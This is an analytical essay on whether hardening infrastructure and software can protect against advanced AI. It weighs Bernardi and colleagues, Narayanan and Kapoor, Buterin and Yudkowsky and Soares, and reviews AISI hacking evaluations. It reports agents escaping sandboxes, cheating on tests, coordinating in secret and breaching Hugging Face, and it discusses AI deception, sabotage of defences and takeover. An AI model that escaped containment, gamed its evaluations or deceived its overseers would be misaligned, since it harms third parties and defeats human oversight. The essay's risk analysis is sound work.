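Restrictions have other weaknesses. People can remove a model's safeguards, as Nielsen noted, and thieves might steal a model that a company keeps private. Limiting what a model knows about viruses may also hinder students and scientists who want to cure diseases. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to work on both the capability itself and what happens after it spreads. They compare this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build for a warmer climate.

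"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path from a capability to its harm into five stages. In the first two, society can change which capabilities exist and who has them. In the last three, it can adapt by avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies this example to an electricity grid.

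| Stage | What happens | What society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | Persuade or require the company not to build it, or to make it refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | A terrorist group gets the model | Release the model in stages, with safeguards on access |
| Use | The group tries to break into the grid's control systems | Avoid: detect intruders early, and agree with other countries to prosecute cyberterrorists |
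| Initial harm | The power goes off | Defend: use AI to find and fix the flaws first, and share warnings between operators |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power and people die | Remedy: install backup power, rehearse restarting the grid, and compensate victims |

States have already used cyberattacks to cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. The worry is that AI could let much smaller groups do the same, including groups that fear retaliation less.

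The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. Suppose the group has a 10 per cent chance of attempting an attack in a given year, an attempt has a 40 per cent chance of cutting the power, and a blackout would kill 5,000 people. The expected toll is $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 5{,}000 = 200$ deaths a year. If society halves each of the three numbers, the toll falls to 25, without any single measure having to be close to perfect.

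Defensive measures affect the danger threshold in different ways. Fixing flaws raises the skill an attacker needs. Measures at the use stage also raise it if they deny the attacker something the attack requires, but the threat of prison only makes people less willing to try. Backup power can raise the threshold for a larger catastrophe by limiting the damage, although it doesn't make the grid harder to attack. The framework therefore supports both a higher threshold and less damage once an attacker crosses it.

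These measures have to be revisited as AI changes, and Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle for doing so. For the grid, officials would first work out how an attack might happen, using what developers disclose about large training runs, tests of models before release and reports of past incidents. Second, they would compare possible responses by cost, likely benefit and interference with ordinary business. Third, they would put the best ones in place and measure the results. If a rehearsed restart took three days instead of the expected one, they would return to the first step with that information. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

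There is some precedent for acting early. By 2024, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. But societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, and that some damage may be irreversible.

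Bernardi and colleagues use their examples to illustrate the framework, and they say they make no claims about the merits of particular measures. The examples aren't evidence that any of the measures would work. The framework can help officials notice that they have spent their whole budget on firewalls and nothing on generators, but they can't use it to estimate how much more capable an attacker would have to be if they also bought generators.

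The case for hardening is weakest in the paper's example of gradual loss of control. In that example, companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better, until people can no longer oversee the results. One suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, much as antitrust agencies break up harmful business arrangements. This assumes that the agencies still have the power to do so and have not handed their own decisions to the same AI. Another suggested defence is to make AI systems act as people wish, but that changes the AI, so it is not adaptation by the paper's own definition.

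### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of superintelligence that Buterin grants. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive.

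Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of AI risk should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The standard fear about AI is that more capable systems will gain more power, and that powerful systems will then escape human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the gain in power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making AI systems want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining that power.

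This claim is bolder than Buterin's in one respect. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop even very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. That would keep the danger threshold above whatever capability AI reaches.

They support this partly with how organizations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with a factory. Operators can also give an AI only the access it needs for a task and install automatic circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a safety limit.

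The robot is a poor test of the most worrying case, because it misbehaves at once. An AI that behaved well until it had power would pass every trial before then. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this objection but regard deception as an important, ordinary engineering problem. They expect better AI to improve both AI systems' ability to deceive and people's ability to detect deception. They may be right, but they give little reason to think detection would stay ahead.

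Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say AI is much easier to control if it has no such advantage. If either prediction is wrong, their position on control is weaker, but the case for protecting hospitals and power grids is not.

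Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss criminals. They would therefore put the main defences in email filters, web browsers and operating systems, and in checks on the materials and equipment for biological weapons. They expect many of the same defences to work against a misaligned AI.

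Their version of resilience includes making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, and less severe if it happens. It therefore supports the case that hardening can raise the threshold as well as reduce the damage. But the essay leaves out military AI, because the subject involves classified capabilities and would need a deeper analysis. This is a large omission for anyone asking how an AI could kill ten million people. Buterin considers people and organizations close to the military the main source of risk.

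### What they have written since

Narayanan and Kapoor have since been more explicit about what would overturn their position. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with AI systems repeatedly building better versions of themselves.

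By July 2026, this condition had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about jobs, and it could be true even if the same milestone made a catastrophe much easier to cause. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay that argues, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

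Two months before the talk, they had addressed the difference between AI's effect on jobs and its use in attacks, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but not of the risks. They replied that the two views rest on different arguments. AI changes employment slowly because organizations have to redesign their work around it. An attacker doesn't have to wait for that, so the risk of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

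Narayanan and Kapoor say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on release can give defenders a few months at most. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk, and propose paying security experts to test them with AI and report the flaws.

One problem for their argument is that their own theory expects hospitals and small government agencies to adopt new technology slowly, while attackers can adopt it at once. They point out that society survived a similar mismatch in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. The comparison is fair for attacks that people can recover from, but it's much less reassuring for a pandemic, which might kill millions before anyone learned from it.

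They also argue that governments have invested little in resilience, despite its usefulness, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of this. Restricting AI companies is easier, because the president can act alone and the companies bear most of the cost. If they are right, the threshold may stay low even where engineers know how to raise it.

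### Similar policies, different premises

Buterin, Bernardi and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor all want to protect vulnerable infrastructure, give defenders access to good AI, and make AI companies disclose more about what they are building. They disagree more about restrictions. Buterin wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty that covers the most advanced computing hardware and doesn't exempt the military. He thinks its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. Bernardi and colleagues would keep restrictions on models alongside adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, because everyone would then depend on a few models and a single leak or flaw could undo the protection. They object less to measures such as US controls on chip exports, which they now call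 modest and open to reasonable disagreement.

Buterin, like Narayanan and Kapoor, is wary of banning open-weight models, but their premises differ so much that their reasons are nearly opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open release because it helps if AI is a normal technology, and they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Buterin thinks wide access matters most if superintelligence is coming, because defence is hopeless only when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Someone who expects superintelligence therefore can't simply combine the two arguments. Whether Buterin's argument outweighs Narayanan and Kapoor's concession depends on whether open models mostly strengthen defenders or mostly create more dangerous systems that nobody can recall.

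The two arguments also assume different speeds. Buterin expects a superintelligent economy to build defences as fast as it builds factories, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to adapt to most of AI's effects. Both arguments are weakest in the intermediate case, where AI already makes attackers much more capable but a hospital still takes years to replace its software.

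## The case that hardening does little against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think that even a massive effort to harden the world probably wouldn't help much against an AI smarter than people. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer and eventually destroys humanity. In the book's online supplement, under *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they consider whether a few more years would change the ending. They grant that governments could make the world a little more secure, for instance by requiring every DNA synthesis laboratory to check its orders, but they expect a superintelligence to get around such measures. They conclude that the realistic time to stop one is before anyone builds it, and in *Resources for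 Chapter 13* they call for a long global ban on advanced AI development.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists among the book's premises that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Hardening is an attempt to make that premise false. Yudkowsky and Soares give four arguments that it would fail, and some of these arguments apply to a much wider range of AI systems than the others do.

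### Useful channels are also harmful ones

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with any channel for doing good also has a channel for doing harm. The argument comes from an older debate about whether developers could keep an AI "in a box", cut off from everything except a few trained gatekeepers. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they say that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make an AI safe but would also stop it from curing cancer. They then imagine an AI that may talk to one person, Alice, and whose developers hope to get new technology from it. Alice would have to carry out many steps that she didn't fully understand, because otherwise people could have invented the technology themselves. The AI would then be acting through her. They think a smart enough AI could also manipulate her, but the argument doesn't need this, because she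 might do harm while sincerely believing that she was making a cancer drug.

A laboratory that makes DNA to order can supply material for a vaccine or a virus, and closing it would stop both. Hardening it by screening orders is meant to stop only the virus, so the screening must be able to tell the two apart. Screening against a list of known viruses, such as smallpox, would miss a new one, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that more intelligent screening would hold up against a sufficiently smart AI.

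The argument shows that no working AI is completely harmless, but it doesn't show that every channel is wide enough for a catastrophe. An AI that only forecasts the weather for one fishing port could send boats into a storm and drown their crews, but it's hard to see how it could kill ten million people that way. The claim that a superintelligence would find a way relies on methods nobody has thought of, which is a different argument.

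Yudkowsky and Soares's better answer is that nobody builds a superintelligence to forecast the weather for one port. AI companies want to have huge effects on the world. They connect their systems to the internet and to people's email because this is profitable, and a company that held back would lose ground to one that didn't. So the argument is strong for the kind of superintelligence that companies are trying to build.

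This argument is weaker against defences that don't have to tell good uses from bad ones. An air filter in a school removes a virus from the air whether it came from a bat, a cult or an AI, and the filter doesn't stop anyone from making vaccines. Several of Buterin's proposals work this way. But a superintelligence could choose a weapon that doesn't travel through the air.

### Methods nobody has listed

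Even if people locked down the internet and every DNA laboratory, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a rogue superintelligence would find another channel. It might start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, but they think it would most likely use a method nobody can anticipate today. In the worked model, such a method is the unlisted route, which limits what hardening the listed routes can achieve.

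MIRI's *The Problem* compares facing a superintelligence to playing chess against Stockfish, a program that no human can beat. Real life offers far more options than a chessboard, so people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and still miss most of the possibilities. A superintelligence could also prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, made a related objection to Buterin's essay. Buterin had considered biological weapons, hacking and persuasion in turn, and had found none of them certain to succeed. Demski replied that the method a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people can come up with. (He also suggested that AIs might sabotage the defences they were asked to build, which is a separate problem.)

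Demski's point is partly about selection, and a toy calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each method's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, independently of the others. If an attacker knows $n$ methods and can tell which is best, the best one has an average chance of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If a method's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the best of three methods will work 75 per cent of the time on average, and the best of 99 will work 99 per cent of the time. A critic who examines three methods could therefore judge each one correctly and still badly underestimate the danger from an AI that knows 99.

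The calculation also shows when hardening would help. Closing the critic's three methods would leave the AI with 96 others, and its best chance would hardly change. But a defence that halved every method's chance of success would cut the AI's best chance from 99 per cent to about 50. Defences this general are rare, but some measures work against many causes of harm. Stored food, for example, helps people survive whether a cyberattack, a war or a volcano has interrupted the supply. Demski's objection is therefore much stronger against defences that each block a single method than against resilience.

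An AI also has more unlisted methods the further ahead of people it is. One slightly better than the best human experts would mostly think of methods those experts could also find, and a government could pay them to look first. MIRI has in mind a much more capable system, at minimum the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which amounts to about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. But it expects such an AI to need fewer experiments and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to test. Even if experiments slowed it a hundredfold, it would still make about two years of progress a week, or a century's worth in a year, and nobody can list the next century's inventions in advance.

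The argument is therefore stronger the further an AI is above human level. But AI abilities are uneven, so a system that seemed roughly human overall might already be able to use unlisted methods in its best subject. Experts in that subject could not then reliably judge what it could do.

### Whether an AI would need its own civilisation

Another possible source of safety is that a single genius can't do much alone. Even the best engineer alive couldn't make a computer chip without mines, factories and thousands of colleagues. If an AI had to assemble all of this before it could threaten anyone, people would have years to notice and plenty of targets to attack.

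Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* that an AI could become numerous almost at once because, as Karnofsky also argued, a company can run many copies of it. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They put little weight on comparing a copy to a person, and use the figure only to show that large numbers are easy to reach. They therefore expect that once AIs are smart enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies will soon be running.

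They expect an AI to use our factories. It could take over our industrial machines, then use existing robots to build better robot factories and existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people.

This is a good answer to the idea that an AI must start from nothing. But it also supports the claim that the danger threshold depends on the world, because an AI that needs to borrow machines can use only those that exist and that it can get control of. A world with few robots and well-guarded laboratories would make the early steps harder. The AI would also depend for a time on human workers and on electricity that people supply, and people might be able to stop it during that period.

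Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots will already be there for an AI to take over. This is a problem for Buterin's hope that a later superintelligence would be less dangerous because defences would have improved, since the extra years could also add machines that an AI could use. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots at all, and that a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

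### Who would secure the internet

People might use AI to do the hardening. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that fairly unintelligent AIs could find and fix many superficial flaws in the world's software, but they think the problems go much deeper. They argue that an AI smart enough to rebuild the whole internet so that a superintelligence couldn't find a gap would almost surely be dangerous itself.

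Many narrow tools might do the hardening, instead of the one very capable system that the argument assumes is necessary. One program could translate old software into a safer programming language, and another could try to prove that the new version behaves like the old one. A third, simple enough for people to understand completely, could check the proof. None of these programs would need to make long-term plans, raise money or understand people.

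In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) gives a reason to think such tools would be less dangerous. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that this combination makes humans so effective and so different from current software. A tool could be excellent at proving things about programs without being autonomous or general. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he proposes ruling out superintelligence and uncontrollable general AI but building many other forms of AI as tools.

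A narrow tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In the working draft *AI security policy*, ekr (2026) calls AI models a powerful dual-use tool for cybersecurity. ekr also warns that an attacker who can supply input to a model can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody yet knows how to remove this risk entirely. A defender who installed such tools everywhere would therefore add to the attack surface.

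Narrow tools offer a possible way out of the dilemma, since much of the repair work may not need a dangerous AI. But the repaired internet might still not withstand a superintelligence. A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down, and an attacker could go after the hardware or the people who run the systems. The repairs wouldn't have to be nearly as complete to stop a criminal gang that has a good AI.

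### How much effort hardening would take

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare what hardening would require with what governments were doing in 2025. The US telephone network was so easy to hack that foreign spies could listen to American officials' calls, and regulators were struggling to fix it. Rules on DNA synthesis were new and incomplete, and even if US regulators had made theirs strict, a laboratory in another country might have filled a suspicious order for enough money. Yudkowsky and Soares say such efforts are useless against a superintelligence, and that efforts that might add even a little security would be far larger and harder. They think hardening the world against even the most foreseeable attacks would be the most difficult thing humanity has ever done.

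They are probably right about the gap, but effort can change. This argument also adds little to the other three, because how much governments spend on hardening matters only if hardening can work against a superintelligence, and in that case low spending is a reason to spend more.

The ban they propose would also take an extraordinary effort, since it would have to cover every country with advanced computing hardware. They could answer that a ban has fewer places to cover, because MIRI's plan would confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, while hardening has to reach every hospital, laboratory and water company. That is a reasonable case for trying the ban first, although many hardening measures don't need every country to agree.

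MIRI does see value in some changes to the world. It says that people could act now to keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent on AI, though the chance may be disappearing. It also wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the systems needed to shut down advanced AI projects, and suggests that this could help with smaller accidents too, such as a widespread internet slowdown caused by AIs stuck in loops with each other.

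### How both claims can be true

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the state of the world never matters. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they describe several futures other than Sable's, including one in which AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy. The AIs often pursue ends that nobody quite intended, and people respond with patches and workarounds. Things are mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, the world crosses a threshold and AIs acting together could cut humanity out if they tried. The patches work for a while because the AIs are still below that threshold.

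Let $w_0$ be today's world, $w_h$ the most hardened world that people could realistically build, and $s$ the capability of a superintelligence. The danger threshold can depend on the world, and hardening can still fail against a superintelligence, if

$$T(w_0) < T(w_h) < s.$$

Suppose hardening raises the capability an AI needs to cause a catastrophe from 60 to 85, and a superintelligence scores 500 on the same scale. Hardening would prevent an AI at 70 from causing a catastrophe, but it would make no difference for an AI at 50, which was already too weak, or for the superintelligence, which is still far above the threshold. MIRI compares a conflict with a superintelligence to one between an 11th-century army and a 21st-century one. Thicker castle walls would have helped an 11th-century king a great deal against a neighbour with slightly better catapults, but not against bombers.

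Buterin would dispute the second inequality, at least for a world with very advanced technology. The other supporters of hardening don't need to dispute it. Bernardi and colleagues' measures would be worthwhile if they stopped terrorists with a model at 70, even if they failed against a model at 500.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how long AI will take to get from 60 to 85. If it takes ten years, hardening completed at the start gives ten years of protection. If it takes ten weeks, the same hardening gives ten weeks, and most of it would have to be finished before anyone knew it was needed.

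Yudkowsky and Soares think the time could be short. MIRI points to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to the best. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a small difference between systems can lead to very different effects, and give the example of a nuclear chain reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons. After 500 generations, less than one neutron is left if each produces 0.98 new ones on average, but there are about 20 million if each produces 1.02.

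Go is a narrow game with fixed rules in which a program can practise against itself millions of times, so it may be a poor guide to biology or politics. No one knows whether intelligence has a critical point like the one in a chain reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that they don't know where any such thresholds are, and they say their main argument works whether AI surpasses people quickly or slowly. They may be right about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but how much good hardening would do in the meantime depends heavily on speed.

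People would also have to use the time well. Hardening could prevent a catastrophe if they spent ten protected years learning how to align a superintelligence, or negotiating the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it would only postpone one if they spent those years building ever more capable AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

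People may not use the time well. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines events that might alarm governments into acting, including AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none would produce an adequate response. Hardening might make a response less likely by preventing some of the smaller disasters that could have served as warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares's gradual future has this problem, because the patches work well enough that people keep connecting AI to more of the economy, and nothing obvious changes when the patches stop being enough.

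## Software: how low the bar is and whether it can be raised

How much hardening could achieve before anyone builds a superintelligence depends partly on how capable an AI must be to do serious harm today. For software, researchers can measure this fairly directly by testing whether an AI can break into a network.

### Two test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network of about 20 computers called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has a foothold needs 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with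 16 for the next best model. About a month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also estimates there that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months.

In a long attack, a small difference in skill at each step greatly changes a model's chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time would finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and one that succeeded about 98.4 per cent of the time would finish 60 per cent. The real steps were not equally hard, since a 96.3 per cent success rate at every step would mean an average of about 18 completed steps, and the actual average was 22.

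The same arithmetic can help defenders, but nobody was defending the network in The Last Ones, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If a security team had even a 5 per cent chance of catching the attacker at each step, a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. AISI had also planted the weaknesses that made the attack possible. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

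AISI's harder test, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

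Zero Energy was still easier than a well-defended company in some ways. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team, one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The mistake makes the result less impressive, but it also shows how hard it is to secure a network, since specialists spent months on a small one with no real users or old equipment and still left an opening by accident.

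Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

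An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports both halves of Haigh's judgement. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent on evasion (avoiding detection), up from 51. AI seems to have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, and an attacker needs only the first skill against a network that nobody is watching.

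Attackers who don't care whom they hit can succeed even if most of their attempts fail. Suppose a criminal gang spends $168 attacking each of a thousand companies, and 2 per cent of the attacks work. The gang has broken into 20 companies for $168,000, or $8,400 each. A security team that stops 98 per cent of attacks protects its own company well, but a country of such companies would still have many breaches.

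OpenAI's scale for cyber risk also depends on the state of the world's defences. OpenAI places a model at the highest level, Critical, if it can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A model that meets this standard would no longer meet it if everyone's defences improved enough. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model was at this level.

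### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into real networks during a test. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well they could hack, and was running them in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. The models still reached the internet and then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

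At Hugging Face, the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked to Hugging Face for clues about how OpenAI would score them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability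 probably could not have. Two of the investigators work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and checking OpenAI's own report was outside their task.

OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The comparison is loose, because it was a different model and hundreds of copies worked together. Still, it suggests that a model's failure against a hardened test network is weak evidence that it can't break into a real company. It also supports Karnofsky's point that the number of copies matters as well as how capable each one is.

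Both victims were technology companies with security staff, and some of the security failures were ordinary. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, although they also used previously unknown flaws. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who led the later response did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents overloaded a shared internal service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter controls, but the agents regained internet access the day the rebuilding finished.

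OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved by the time OpenAI asked it to (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). An ordinary security response can therefore limit the damage even when the defender doesn't know who or what is attacking.

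OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This may be true, but those guardrails apply only to OpenAI's own models, so they would not protect Hugging Face from someone running a different model on private computers.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during security tests. Later that month, its Mythos 5 model targeted real software developers during an AISI test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

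### Whether developers can find every bug first

Buterin expects that developers will eventually find every serious bug before they release a program, because they can use the same AI as attackers and use it first. A program has a finite number of bugs, and each one the developer removes is gone for good. If he is right, better AI makes software insecure for a while and then much more secure than it has ever been.

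To find every serious bug in a program that has many, a developer's AI must be very reliable at finding each one. If there are $n$ such bugs and the AI finds each independently with probability $q$, it finds them all with probability $q^n$. With 100 bugs, that probability is about 37 per cent when $q$ is 99 per cent, and about 99 per cent when $q$ is 99.99 per cent.

The developer's position is better than the 37 per cent figure suggests, because an attacker with the same AI would probably miss many of the same bugs. The program may then be safe until someone builds a better model, which might find bugs in everything already on sale. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-6 Astra solved a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve every time. Developers would have to check all their old programs again with each new model, and their customers would have to install the repairs. Buterin's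 argument is therefore strongest for a future in which AI is so good at finding bugs that a better model would find no more, and much weaker for the years before then.

AI can already help defenders. Over two weeks, staff at AISI used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. But AISI has its own engineering and security teams, who could judge what the models found and make the repairs.

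Formal verification could give stronger protection than searching for bugs. Engineers specify a property that a program must have, such as never showing one patient's records to another, and then prove mathematically that the program has it. The proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody has tested. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, whole classes of bugs could disappear from important programs.

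Attackers could get in even if software had no bugs. According to the NCSC's annual review, as reported in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88 per cent of incidents at large organizations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, sending deceptive messages or misusing valid accounts. The last two do not require a bug, because a program that works as intended lets in anyone with a valid password. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, help against both, and the NCSC recommends them.

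Sandboxing is meant to limit the damage from bugs that remain in software. If a hospital opens every email attachment in a sealed compartment, a malicious attachment has to break out before it can reach the patient records. But most compartments need some connection to the outside to be useful. OpenAI's agents needed software packages for their tasks, so the company let them use an internal service that could reach the internet, and the agents got out through it. This is a small example of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that useful channels are also harmful ones. OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further, which should help but is less convenient.

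Developers can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is one example. Another is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced alongside Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes it as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. Early access makes sense because many organizations use the same software. If the maker of a popular operating system finds a flaw, one repair can protect millions of computers.

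This head start is short. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking in mid-2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, but AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. If Haigh is right, defenders have a few months to find the flaws that GPT-6 Astra can find, repair them and get the repairs installed everywhere, which AI speeds up much less than it does finding the flaws.

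### Old systems and slow repairs

A repair protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The danger therefore depends on a race. If an organization takes $t_p$ days to install a repair and attackers take $t_e$ days to work out how to use the flaw, the organization is exposed for

$$\max(0,\ t_p - t_e)$$

days. Suppose a hospital installs repairs after 15 days. If attackers need 20 days, it is safe from this flaw. If AI cuts their time to one day, the same hospital is exposed for 14 days, although its staff work just as quickly as before. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Haigh advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

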